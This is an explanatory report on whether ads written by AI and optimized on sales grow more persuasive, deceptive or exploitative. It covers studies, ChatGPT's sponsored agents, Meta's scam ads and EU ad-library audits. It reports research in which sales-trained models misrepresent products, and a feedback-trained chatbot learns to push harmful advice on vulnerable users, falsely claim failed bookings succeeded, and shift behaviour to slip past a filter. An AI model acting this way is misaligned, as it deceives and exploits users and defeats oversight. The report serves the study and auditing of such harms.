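A company might also have such an ability without knowing it. In the 2025 study, two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. That is more than Hackenburg and colleagues gained from their own persuasion training, although OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the model more politically persuasive.

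Such an ability would show up in the test described earlier, in which random groups see first-round ads, tenth-round ads or no ad. The ads should be for products that weren't in the training data. If 40 people in 10,000 buy without an ad, 42 with the first-round ads and 50 with the tenth-round ads, the incremental effect has risen fivefold, from 2 to 10 extra buyers per 10,000 people.

Detecting that difference would take about 115,000 people per group, compared with 42 million for a 20% improvement. A platform with billions of users could therefore find a large gain quickly if it looked for one, but could easily miss a modest one.

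The company could also have the first-round and tenth-round generators write messages on the political issues from the 2025 study and test them on survey participants. It could then compare its results directly with the academic ones and see whether a generator trained on sales had learned anything that works outside shopping.

### Ads inside chatbots

Chatbot ads can combine the long conversations used in the experiments with the purchase data used in the loop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well a chatbot can sell. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored".

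| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Moving the ads into a chat made little difference unless the chatbot argued for them. The labels produced only a small drop, from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. When the chatbot hid its promotion of the ads, only about 15% of participants noticed any bias.

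These preferences were weak, however. Offered $1 in place of the book they had chosen, about two thirds of participants took the dollar, and the persuasive chatbots didn't significantly change that share. The chatbots were very good at steering people from one book to another, but there is no sign that they made people want a book more.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that by 21 October OpenAI was offering the ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. In July OpenAI added bidding optimized for conversions, which Boston 25 News' *ChatGPT ads aren't just for big brands anymore* (2026) describes as showing ads to people likely to convert.

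Most of these are still ordinary ads placed next to a conversation. The format closest to the experiments is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI introduced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that represents the business. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI labels these agents, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, and began with selected US advertisers. An optional tool adapts an ad's headline and description to the user's conversation. By late November, some advertisers could add such an agent to their campaigns and businesses outside the US could create one, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

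The separation matters because in Salvi and colleagues' experiments the shopping assistant itself did the selling. People may be more guarded with an agent that openly works for a shop. Nobody appears to have published a test of that arrangement.

Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites early figures from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, in which 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT ads led to a conversion, compared with 1.17% for Google Search ads. This gap doesn't show that chatbots are poor persuaders, because people who click a search ad may be closer to buying, and the figures don't isolate visits that followed a conversation with a sponsored agent.

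OpenAI is, however, collecting the kind of data a persuasion loop would need. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that businesses see only the themes of their agents' conversations, while OpenAI keeps the transcripts. Advertisers can also send OpenAI their conversion data, and the company is piloting tests that compare regions to estimate the sales its ads cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. If OpenAI linked the transcripts to the sales, it could train a reward model much like the one in the 2025 study, using purchases instead of opinions.

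Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 transcripts from their 2026 experiments with human experts. They withheld the rest partly because transcripts labelled with how well they persuaded people could be used to train persuasive models. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it trains its sponsored agents on sales.

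## Checking whether optimized ads become deceptive or exploitative

A generator trained on sales gets the same reward for a sale whether the ad was true or false. Suppose the blanket shop has 900 blankets in stock and an ad says "Only forty left". The claim is false, but the software has data only on purchases, not on stock. If the claim increases sales, more of the next batch of ads will include it, even if nobody at the shop or the platform intends to deceive customers.

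### How a false claim spreads

Say a share q of the generator's drafts contain a false claim, and such a draft beats an honest one with probability w. The platform tests drafts in pairs and trains the generator to imitate the winners. The share of winners with a false claim is

q² + 2q(1 − q)w

If 2% of drafts initially contain false claims and those drafts beat honest ones 60% of the time, their share rises to 2.4% after one round and 11% after ten. If they win only 40% of the time, because buyers recognize the claims as false, their share falls to about 0.2% after ten rounds. Optimization therefore favors false claims only if they sell better than honest ones and nothing else in the reward penalizes them. Baidu's Interactor, whose reward is reduced for claims that the advertiser's page doesn't support, got better quality ratings from human evaluators than the system it replaced.

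An ad can also be harmful without being false. If an ad says that only forty blankets are left, and that is true, it may still work mainly on people who panic easily or can't control their spending. Taking advantage of such a weakness to sell is exploitative, and fact-checking the ad wouldn't detect it.

### Testing the mechanism on simulated shoppers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a language model on sales makes it less honest. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronics listed on Amazon and were instructed to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 customers with different personalities, some borrowed from fiction, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read two pitches and had to buy one of the products.

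El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the pitches that most customers chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. GPT-4o then classified pitches for 1,024 new products as misrepresentation or not.

| Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative rise |
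|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference.

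The "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of choices instead of 50%. Every customer had to buy something, so the figure doesn't measure whether anyone would buy more electronics.

The rise in deception is small in absolute terms. With text feedback, Llama's average number of flagged pitches rose from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those runs it flagged 26 from each model. The whole 14% rise comes from the other run, in which it flagged 28 from the trained model and 18 from the untrained one. By the rule of thumb for split tests, reliably detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% would take about 37,000 pitches from each model.

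There is better evidence that training raises the rate of flagged pitches at least slightly. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With two audiences and two models, they could compare an untrained model with its two trained versions four times. The untrained model had the lowest rate in all four comparisons, which would happen only about once in 80 tries if training made no difference. The largest absolute increase was from 2.44% to 3.58%, for Llama trained with text feedback and the second audience.

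But deception can't explain much of the improvement in sales. In the last row of the table, the share of pitches flagged rose by about 3 in 1,000. Even if each of those extra pitches had won every customer, they would account for less than 0.2 percentage points of the 5.9-point gain. Nearly all of the gain came from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. Some of these may still have been exaggerated, such as a trained model's pitch for a watch case that mentioned "high-quality materials." The link between deception and sales was also weak for Qwen, whose flagged pitches rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning while its sales hardly changed.

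### How far the result generalizes

The social media results were less consistent. With text feedback, Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the 188.6% increase reported in the abstract. Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts got more likes than before. The size of Qwen's increase also depends on the baseline. The audience doesn't affect the untrained model's posts, so its disinformation rate should be about the same in both versions of the experiment, but it was 1.66% in the first and 2.70% in the second. From 2.70%, a rise to 4.79% is an increase of 77%. Across all three tasks, 18 of the 20 measures of harmful content rose with the first audience and 13 rose with the second.

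Part of the uncertainty comes from the judge's instructions. For sales, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimized conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive, which only indirectly tests whether the pitch's claims are true. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches. For social media, "disinformation" meant any number that wasn't in the source article, so the judge would miss an invented quotation.

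El and Zou also showed real people 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. The trained model's description won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same as in the simulation. The statistical test treats the 925 answers as independent, but they came from only 38 people and 49 pairs, so the margin of error should be wider than the paper implies. The result suggests that the gain in persuasion carries over to people, but it can't show that deception persuades them, because at a rate of 2.6% only about one of the 49 descriptions from the trained model would have been deceptive. Participants also only said which description would make them likelier to buy, so the study didn't measure whether they would return a product that didn't match its description.

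No direct replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the closest independent test of the mechanism, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over groceries with another copy of the model. The only reward was profit. Depending on the algorithm, training the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. With the algorithm that produced the 47% increase, the average buyer paid more than the goods were worth to them.

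GPT-5.2 rated the trained seller as less honest, by up to 0.72 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The untrained commercial models in the study also misled each other regularly, and the better-informed side usually got the worse deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the harm from training came through the offers, while the wording stayed bland. In both studies, honesty fell somewhat after training for profit or sales, but it isn't clear in either study that dishonesty produced the gains.

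### Finding the people who are easiest to exploit

An average can hide the worst harm. Suppose 2% of the people who see the blanket ads are compulsive shoppers, and the shop compares a calm ad with a pressuring one.

| Sales per 100,000 people | 98,000 ordinary shoppers | 2,000 compulsive shoppers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm ad for everyone | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Pressuring ad for everyone | 39 | 40 | 79 |
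| Calm ad for ordinary shoppers, pressuring ad for compulsive ones | 49 | 40 | 89 |

The pressuring ad puts off ordinary shoppers but still wins the overall test. A system that can match ads to people does even better by showing each group a different ad, so anyone who tests the system on ordinary shoppers will see only the calm ad.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this pattern in a chatbot. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom asked for advice about problems such as addiction. Most users rated good advice highly. A minority, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, gave a thumbs up when it encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the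 chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. It also learned to do this when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible.

The simulated users liked harmful advice because the researchers had told the model playing them to respond that way. The experiment shows that training can find susceptible people if they exist and their feedback rewards exploitation, but it doesn't show how many real people are like that. Williams and colleagues ran no tests with real users, partly for ethical reasons. They expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. The newer methods in the bargaining study produced a seller that left buyers worse off, but none of those buyers was designed to be easier to exploit than the others, so it is still unknown whether these methods are also better at finding susceptible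 people.

In an ad system, the generator could write both blanket ads without needing to recognize anyone, and the delivery system could learn from past purchases who responds to each one.

### Scam ads on Meta

Meta's delivery system already appears to do something similar with fraudulent ads, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025 (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to the documents, because the personalization system selects ads based on people's interests. A click on an ad for a fake investment scheme counts as an interest in investments, so someone who nearly fell for one scam may be shown another.

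According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta banned advertisers only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. To discourage other suspected scammers, it charged them more to win an auction, but this also earned Meta more from each ad they still ran.

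Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. He also said that when Meta tested the higher charges, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly.

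A second Reuters report, from December 2025, suggests the amount of fraud depends heavily on how hard Meta tries to stop it. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary.

The documents describe a delivery system that optimizes for response and, as a side effect, brings fraudulent ads to people who have already responded to one. They don't show how much additional money those people lost. None of this shows that a generator has learned to deceive, since the scammers chose to commit fraud and supplied the ads. The 10% also includes illegal casinos and banned medical products.

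The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest is challenging this division between the advertiser's fraud and the platform's software in a lawsuit against Meta. Scammers have used his likeness to promote fake cryptocurrency investments, and his lawyers argue that Meta's AI tools optimized and personalized the ads. Data from Meta's systems might have shown whether the tools did so. The Straits Times' *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge found that Meta had destroyed such data or let it be erased. He called this gross negligence but did not find that Meta intended to cause harm.

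Other lawsuits add allegations rather than new evidence. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). Its complaint alleges that Meta let scammers use its algorithms and user data to target the most vulnerable users (VI Consortium, *Virgin Islands Sues Meta Alleging Consumer Fraud*). The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026, and much of its case rests on the Reuters reporting (Lennett, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*, 2026). Santa Clara County in California sued in May, according to an announcement by BLB&G, one of the county's outside law firms (*Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution*, 2026). In August, however, a California judge dismissed a suit against Meta over scammers who posed as financial professionals, though the plaintiffs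 could amend it once more (Price, *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again*, 2026).

### Checks a developer can run

The most obvious check is to compare every claim in an ad with the facts about the product. Software could look up the shop's stock and reject "only forty left" when there are 900 blankets. This check works only for facts in the records. One of El and Zou's trained models described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention but might have been true. A scammer can also supply false product data, and the ad will match it. The check also misses true statements that mislead, such as "only forty left" when another 500 blankets arrive on Friday.

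If developers use the same check during training, the generator may learn to get around it. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to tell users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. When they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in standard safety examples helped little in the addiction conversations, even when those examples made up to 75% of the training data. It improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, so those scores were misleading. A developer should therefore keep at least one judge out of training and use it only to compare early and late versions of the generator.

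Including refunds and complaints in the reward addresses the problem more directly. Suppose a shop earns $30 when it sells a blanket and pays $10 in postage if the customer returns it.

| | Sales | Returns | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only forty" ad | 100 | 30 | $1,800 |
| Loom ad | 80 | 5 | $2,200 |

A generator rewarded for profit after returns, rather than for sales, would learn from the loom ad instead of the "only forty" ad. But returns take weeks to arrive and are much rarer than sales. If one impression in 1,000 leads to a purchase, detecting a rise in the return rate from 5% to 10% takes about 440 purchases, or 440,000 impressions, for each ad. People who never realize that an ad misled them don't complain, and victims of fraud often can't get a refund. Complaints also help only if someone acts on them, and in 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly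 rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

Penalties may also fail when competition is fierce. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market with language models as sellers. Seller ratings combined with warrants, a form of guarantee, kept deception near zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or debt. In a price war, even with warrants, deception rose to about the level of markets with only ratings.

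Human reviewers can catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as an ad that preys on grief, but they can't read everything. If 2.6% of a large batch is deceptive, a reviewer who reads 50 ads has a 27% chance of seeing no deceptive ones. A reviewer who reads ads one at a time may also approve each mention of low stock without noticing that such ads have gone from a tenth of the batch to most of it. Counting the main types of appeal in each round would reveal that drift. Reviewers also can't tell from an ad alone who will see it.

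To check this, the developer has to compare sales, returns and complaints among people who may be vulnerable with those among everyone else. An effect as extreme as the one on compulsive shoppers would show up after about 430 vulnerable people had seen each ad. Detecting a subtler effect, such as the doubled conversion rate in the earlier example, would take about 60,000 vulnerable people per ad, or 3 million impressions per ad if they are 2% of the audience. Simulated vulnerable users are cheaper, but they only cover weaknesses that the developer thought of. Williams and colleagues found that general tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the chatbot that targeted 2% of users. They recommend inspecting conversations like those in the training data, but usually only the developer has that data.

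The developer also needs to know who is vulnerable. Age is easy to record, but a gambling problem or a recent bereavement usually isn't, and collecting such data would create a list that scammers would want. The blanket shop could see from Meta's reports that an ad reached mostly people over 65, but not that it reached mostly people in debt.

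## Auditing the ads from outside the platform

A journalist who suspects that the blanket shop's ads are becoming more deceptive can look them up in ad libraries (also called repositories), the searchable databases of ads that Meta, Google and TikTok publish. Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to maintain one. The journalist can't see the shop's stock records, Meta's sales data or drafts that never ran.

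### What the libraries show

Article 39 of the DSA requires a large platform to publish the content of each ad it shows in the EU, along with who paid for it, when it ran, which groups the advertiser wanted to reach and how many people saw it. The platform must keep this information available for a year after the ad last ran.

The ad libraries contain less outside the EU. Anyone can search the ads now running on Meta's platforms, but Meta's *Ad Library Tools* lists an archive of old ads only for those about politics or social issues and those shown in the EU. According to *Threads*, from the Rio de Janeiro research lab NetLab UFRJ, the UK also gets a one-year archive of all ads. In Brazil, a researcher can view an ordinary commercial ad only while it is running. Google provides details about audiences only for certain countries and regions, according to its *Ads transparency*.

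| | Meta | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads in the EU | Running now or within the past year | Running now or within the past year | Running now or within the past year |
| Audience | Some targeting and delivery information | Targeting information, number of recipients | Targeting, plus gender, age group and country of people reached (promised in 2025) |
| AI generation | Not among the listed details | Label on the ad, opened from its menu | Not among its main promises |
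| Rejected drafts, campaign objective, clicks, sales | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The last row contains most of what a study of the loop would need. Meta's library shows visitors several versions of an ad, but not which one sold more blankets. If the shop's ads switch from talking about looms to talking about dwindling stock over a summer, the journalist can't tell whether sales data, a new employee or a nearly empty storeroom caused the change.

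According to Search Engine Land, Google adds its AI label automatically when advertisers use Google's own AI tools, but advertisers who use other companies' tools control the disclosure themselves. An ad without the label may therefore still be AI-written, and the label doesn't show whether the AI learned from earlier results.

The law also makes an exception for ads that platforms take down. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that when a platform removes an ad for being illegal or breaking its rules, the repository must stop showing the ad's content and who was behind it. Outsiders can therefore no longer read the ads that Meta has caught deceiving people, unless they saved copies.

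Meta stopped allowing political ads, which it documents in the most detail, on its EU platforms on 6 October 2025. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to a new EU law on political advertising.

### Testing the libraries against real browsers

*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) checked the libraries against what people saw. Volunteers in Germany had installed Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records ads along with the platform's answer to "Why am I seeing this ad?". The researchers sampled 500 of these explanations a month from each of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, from September 2024 to March 2025, and compared them with the library entries.

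Google's ad library lacked 46.5% of the targeting attributes that YouTube had shown to users, and X's lacked 28.9% of those that X had shown. Meta's library disclosed only demographics and location, although about a third of Instagram's ad explanations concerned people's interests or behavior.

Some of these gaps may be legal, because the DSA requires the explanation to cover the main reasons a person saw an ad, including the platform's own, while the library has to list the groups the advertiser meant to reach. But in controlled experiments, Benzaamia and colleagues found that all three companies' libraries also wrongly attributed every targeting choice to the advertiser, including some the platform had added. If the delivery system moves the blanket ads toward people who were already shopping for blankets, an auditor who trusts the library will think the shop targeted them.

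Earlier tests also found shortcomings. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation examined twelve platforms and concluded that none had a repository adequate for systematic auditing. In a study of political ads in six EU countries, Liberties criticized Google's library for having no keyword search. Without keyword search, a researcher can look up the blanket shop but can't find every advertiser who claims to have only forty items left.

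The DSA also requires large platforms to pay for an outside audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviews the first four audit reports on major social media platforms. EY wrote the reports for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG wrote the one for TikTok. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), these audits rely mostly on methods from financial reporting and IT controls. Such methods are much better suited to checking whether a company follows its procedures than to detecting whether its ads have become pushier.

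### Enforcement against X and TikTok

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three violations was that X's ad repository was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use effectively (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The other two concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and researchers' access to public data.

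The Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the repository in July 2026. According to Pala (2026), in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*, X promised the full content of each ad, the web address it links to, better search filters, and an API (an interface that lets software download the data). X also agreed to show search results on the page instead of in downloadable spreadsheets. The European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, especially its audit arrangements. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), it clarified several points in response and gave X six months to carry out the plan. X therefore has until about mid-January 2027, with the outside audit to follow.

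TikTok avoided a fine by making binding promises, which the Commission accepted on the same day it fined X. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act* lists them. TikTok will show each ad as it appears in users' feeds, update its ad library within 24 hours, and give the advertiser's targeting criteria and totals for the people reached. MediaPost reported that TikTok had two to twelve months, depending on the promise, so the last deadlines should fall around December 2026. There appears to be no independent test of the improved library yet.

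Even if both companies do everything they promised, their libraries will still lack the last row of the table.

### Asking for the internal data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request more data. They can apply to a platform for public data, such as posts and likes, or they can ask a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" and to order the platform to hand over internal data. The second route opened in late October 2025. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, told a Paris meeting in November 2026 that it covers data on what content individuals were shown and the results of platforms' tests of their algorithms (Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*). In principle, researchers could therefore use it to obtain the results of experiments that would show whether ads have become more persuasive.

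To qualify, a researcher must belong to a research organization, have no commercial interests in the work, disclose its funding and show that the data will be secure. The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. A study of deceptive ads could probably meet this condition, because the DSA counts harm to consumer protection among those risks. The Irish regulator usually decides, because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform can ask for changes.

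In practice, it has been slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an application they helped file on the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on hidden influencer marketing and paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The regulator rejected it in February 2026 on five of seven grounds. Among other things, the team had not justified the data and periods it requested, and had not proved that its members were researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, because they treated the application like a grant proposal when it is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff.

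Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them on advertising transparency, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. No approval of an ad-related request appears to have been announced by early December.

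### Collecting evidence without the platform's permission

Researchers who can't get internal data can buy ads and see who receives them. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook ads with the same targeting but different content, then checked Facebook's reports on the audience. An ad for lumber jobs reached an audience about 90% male, while one for supermarket cashiers reached an audience about 85% female. They also ran ads with almost completely transparent images, which looked blank to people but could still be read by software. Delivery was still skewed, which means that Facebook's software caused the skew, rather than users' reactions.

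An ad may reach more men than women, or the reverse, because they differ in their qualifications for the job. To control for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different shares of women, such as delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart. They found a gender skew in who saw the ads on Facebook that qualifications couldn't explain, but found no such skew on LinkedIn.

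A paired-ad study shows how the delivery system treats the researchers' ads, but not what other advertisers' generators write. An advertiser account also gives access to the platform's generator, so an auditor could enter the same hundred honest product descriptions every month, including one for a blanket with 900 in stock, and save the suggestions without running the ads. If the generator suggested "only forty left" more often over time, she would catch the change before any shop published it. She would also see drafts that the public ad libraries leave out.

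Researchers have studied other advertisers' ads by asking volunteers to share the ads they see in their browsers. In 2020 the NYU Ad Observatory, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, released a browser extension that copied the political ads on volunteers' Facebook pages, along with Facebook's explanations for showing them. Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. It said the extension collected information about people who hadn't consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla had reviewed the code and found that it didn't collect friends' posts, and an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research.

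Volunteers' data are still valuable, as the test of the libraries in Germany shows. But people who install such an extension probably care more about advertising than most people do, and a browser extension can't record the ads shown in the phone app.

Audits that use test accounts don't need volunteers. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, created 1,000 simulated web users, told Google that half were men and half were women, and had all of them visit job sites. An ad for coaching toward jobs paying over $200,000 then appeared 1,852 times for the "men" and 318 times for the "women". The researchers had varied only gender, so they could say it caused the difference, but they couldn't tell whether Google, the advertiser or competition from other advertisers was responsible.

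This method suits questions about who gets exploited. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, a study of how TikTok advertises to minors, rejects paired ads for that purpose because they show who receives an ad, not which ads a particular kind of user sees. A researcher could use test accounts to check Reuters' report that clicking on a scam ad brings more of them. One set of accounts would click on a dubious investment ad, an otherwise identical set would scroll past it, and the researcher would compare the ads both sets saw over the next month. However, platforms try to detect and delete fake accounts, and a simulated shopper has no debts, bereavement or real purchases for the software to learn from.

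### An audit for drift toward deception

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether automated ads make more false claims as the software learns. Using the EU libraries, she could do the following:

1. Choose several thousand advertisers in advance, some of whom let software write their ads and some of whom write their own.
2. Save every new ad variant each day, along with the page it links to, before the platform removes the ad or the shop edits the page.
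3. After a year, mix ads from the first and last months, and strip out dates and anything that reveals which group an advertiser is in.
4. Have the same judge, human or AI, classify every ad as deceptive or not, with a second judge checking a sample.
5. Compare the change among automated advertisers with the change among manual ones.

Blind classification matters because a judge who expects ads to get worse may be stricter with recent ones. An AI judge also has to stay the same version throughout, or an update could look like a change in the ads. The manual group controls for anything that affects all advertisers, such as a Christmas rush when shops all claim to be running out of stock.

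The libraries don't identify the two groups, so the auditor would have to ask advertisers how they work and trust their answers. Advertisers who choose automation may also be more or less careful than the rest. Randomly assigning advertisers to a generator, as Meta did with AdLlama, would solve this, but it would require the cooperation of either Meta or many shops.

She can check some claims from outside the shop. If the "only forty" ad has run unchanged for six weeks, the number is probably false. She could also test it by trying to put 41 blankets in the online basket. "Sale ends tonight" is false if the library shows the same ad running two weeks later and the price hasn't changed.

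The audit has to be large if the drift is small. The top row of the table uses the rates from El and Zou's simulation, and the sample sizes come from the earlier rule of thumb for split tests. The numbers in the right-hand column are larger because comparing two changes involves twice as much chance variation as measuring one.

| Rise in deceptive ads | Automated ads needed per period | Ads needed per group per period, with manual ads for comparison |
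|---|---|---|
| 2.28% to 2.60% | 37,000 | 74,000 |
| 2.28% to 3.00% | 7,900 | 16,000 |
| 2.28% to 4.56% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The top row requires almost 300,000 ads across two groups and two periods. Software could process that many, but a few research assistants could not. At a minute per ad, one person would need about 620 hours to read 37,000.

An imperfect judge increases the number of ads the auditor needs, because its errors shrink the measured difference between the periods. Suppose the true rates of deceptive ads are 2.28% and 2.60%, and the judge catches 80% of deceptive ads but also wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The flagged share then rises only from 3.8% to 4.0%, and the auditor needs about 96,000 ads per period instead of 37,000. Ads from the same shop also increase the number needed, because they tend to resemble each other, so 20 ads from one advertiser provide less information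 than 20 from different ones. Following the same advertisers throughout offsets some of this increase, because each shop's lasting habits cancel out.

A doubling of deception is much easier to find, and a university team could detect one with a few thousand ads. But the 2.28% comes from a simulation, and the rate in live advertising could be quite different, so a pilot study of 2,000 ads would be a sensible first step. The auditor should also weight each ad by how many people it reached, where the library gives that number, because one false claim shown to a million people matters more than fifty that hardly anyone saw.

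### Why the audit can't measure persuasion

Even a perfect drift audit would show how the ads changed, but not why. If scarcity claims doubled over the year, the cause could be persuasion, audience selection or a fashion among advertisers. How long an ad runs doesn't reveal the cause either, because shops keep ads that are credited with many sales, whatever caused those sales, and sometimes drop ads because the budget has run out.

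Measuring persuasion requires a holdout experiment. An outsider can run a small one with a cooperative shop that has saved its ads from the first and tenth rounds. Detecting a fivefold rise in the sales an ad causes takes about 115,000 people per group, as calculated earlier. At an assumed $10 per 1,000 impressions, showing each of the two ads once to 115,000 people would cost $2,300 in total. Detecting a 20% rise takes 42 million people per ad, or $840,000 in total, which is more than most academic researchers or a blanket shop could afford.

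The outsider would still depend on the platform to form the groups and match purchases to them. She could instead run the ads in randomly chosen regions and use the shop's own sales records, as eBay did, but regional sales fluctuate so much that she could detect only a large effect. A result from one shop is also weak evidence about others. A platform already has thousands of holdout experiments across its advertisers, so these are the most useful thing to request under Article 40.

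### Objections to giving outsiders more

Platforms object that their data are sensitive and that researchers might mishandle them. Bruns reports that Weller replied in her talk that the same platforms regularly sell these data to customers. For the test of first-round and tenth-round ads, a researcher would need only six totals (the number of people and the number of purchases in each of three groups), which identify nobody. The objection is stronger for studies of vulnerable people, which might need individual records of debt or illness. Tech Policy Press also raised the risk of governments pressuring universities to hand over the data they receive. Studies that use individual records would need a secure facility that releases only checked results, even if that slows the work.

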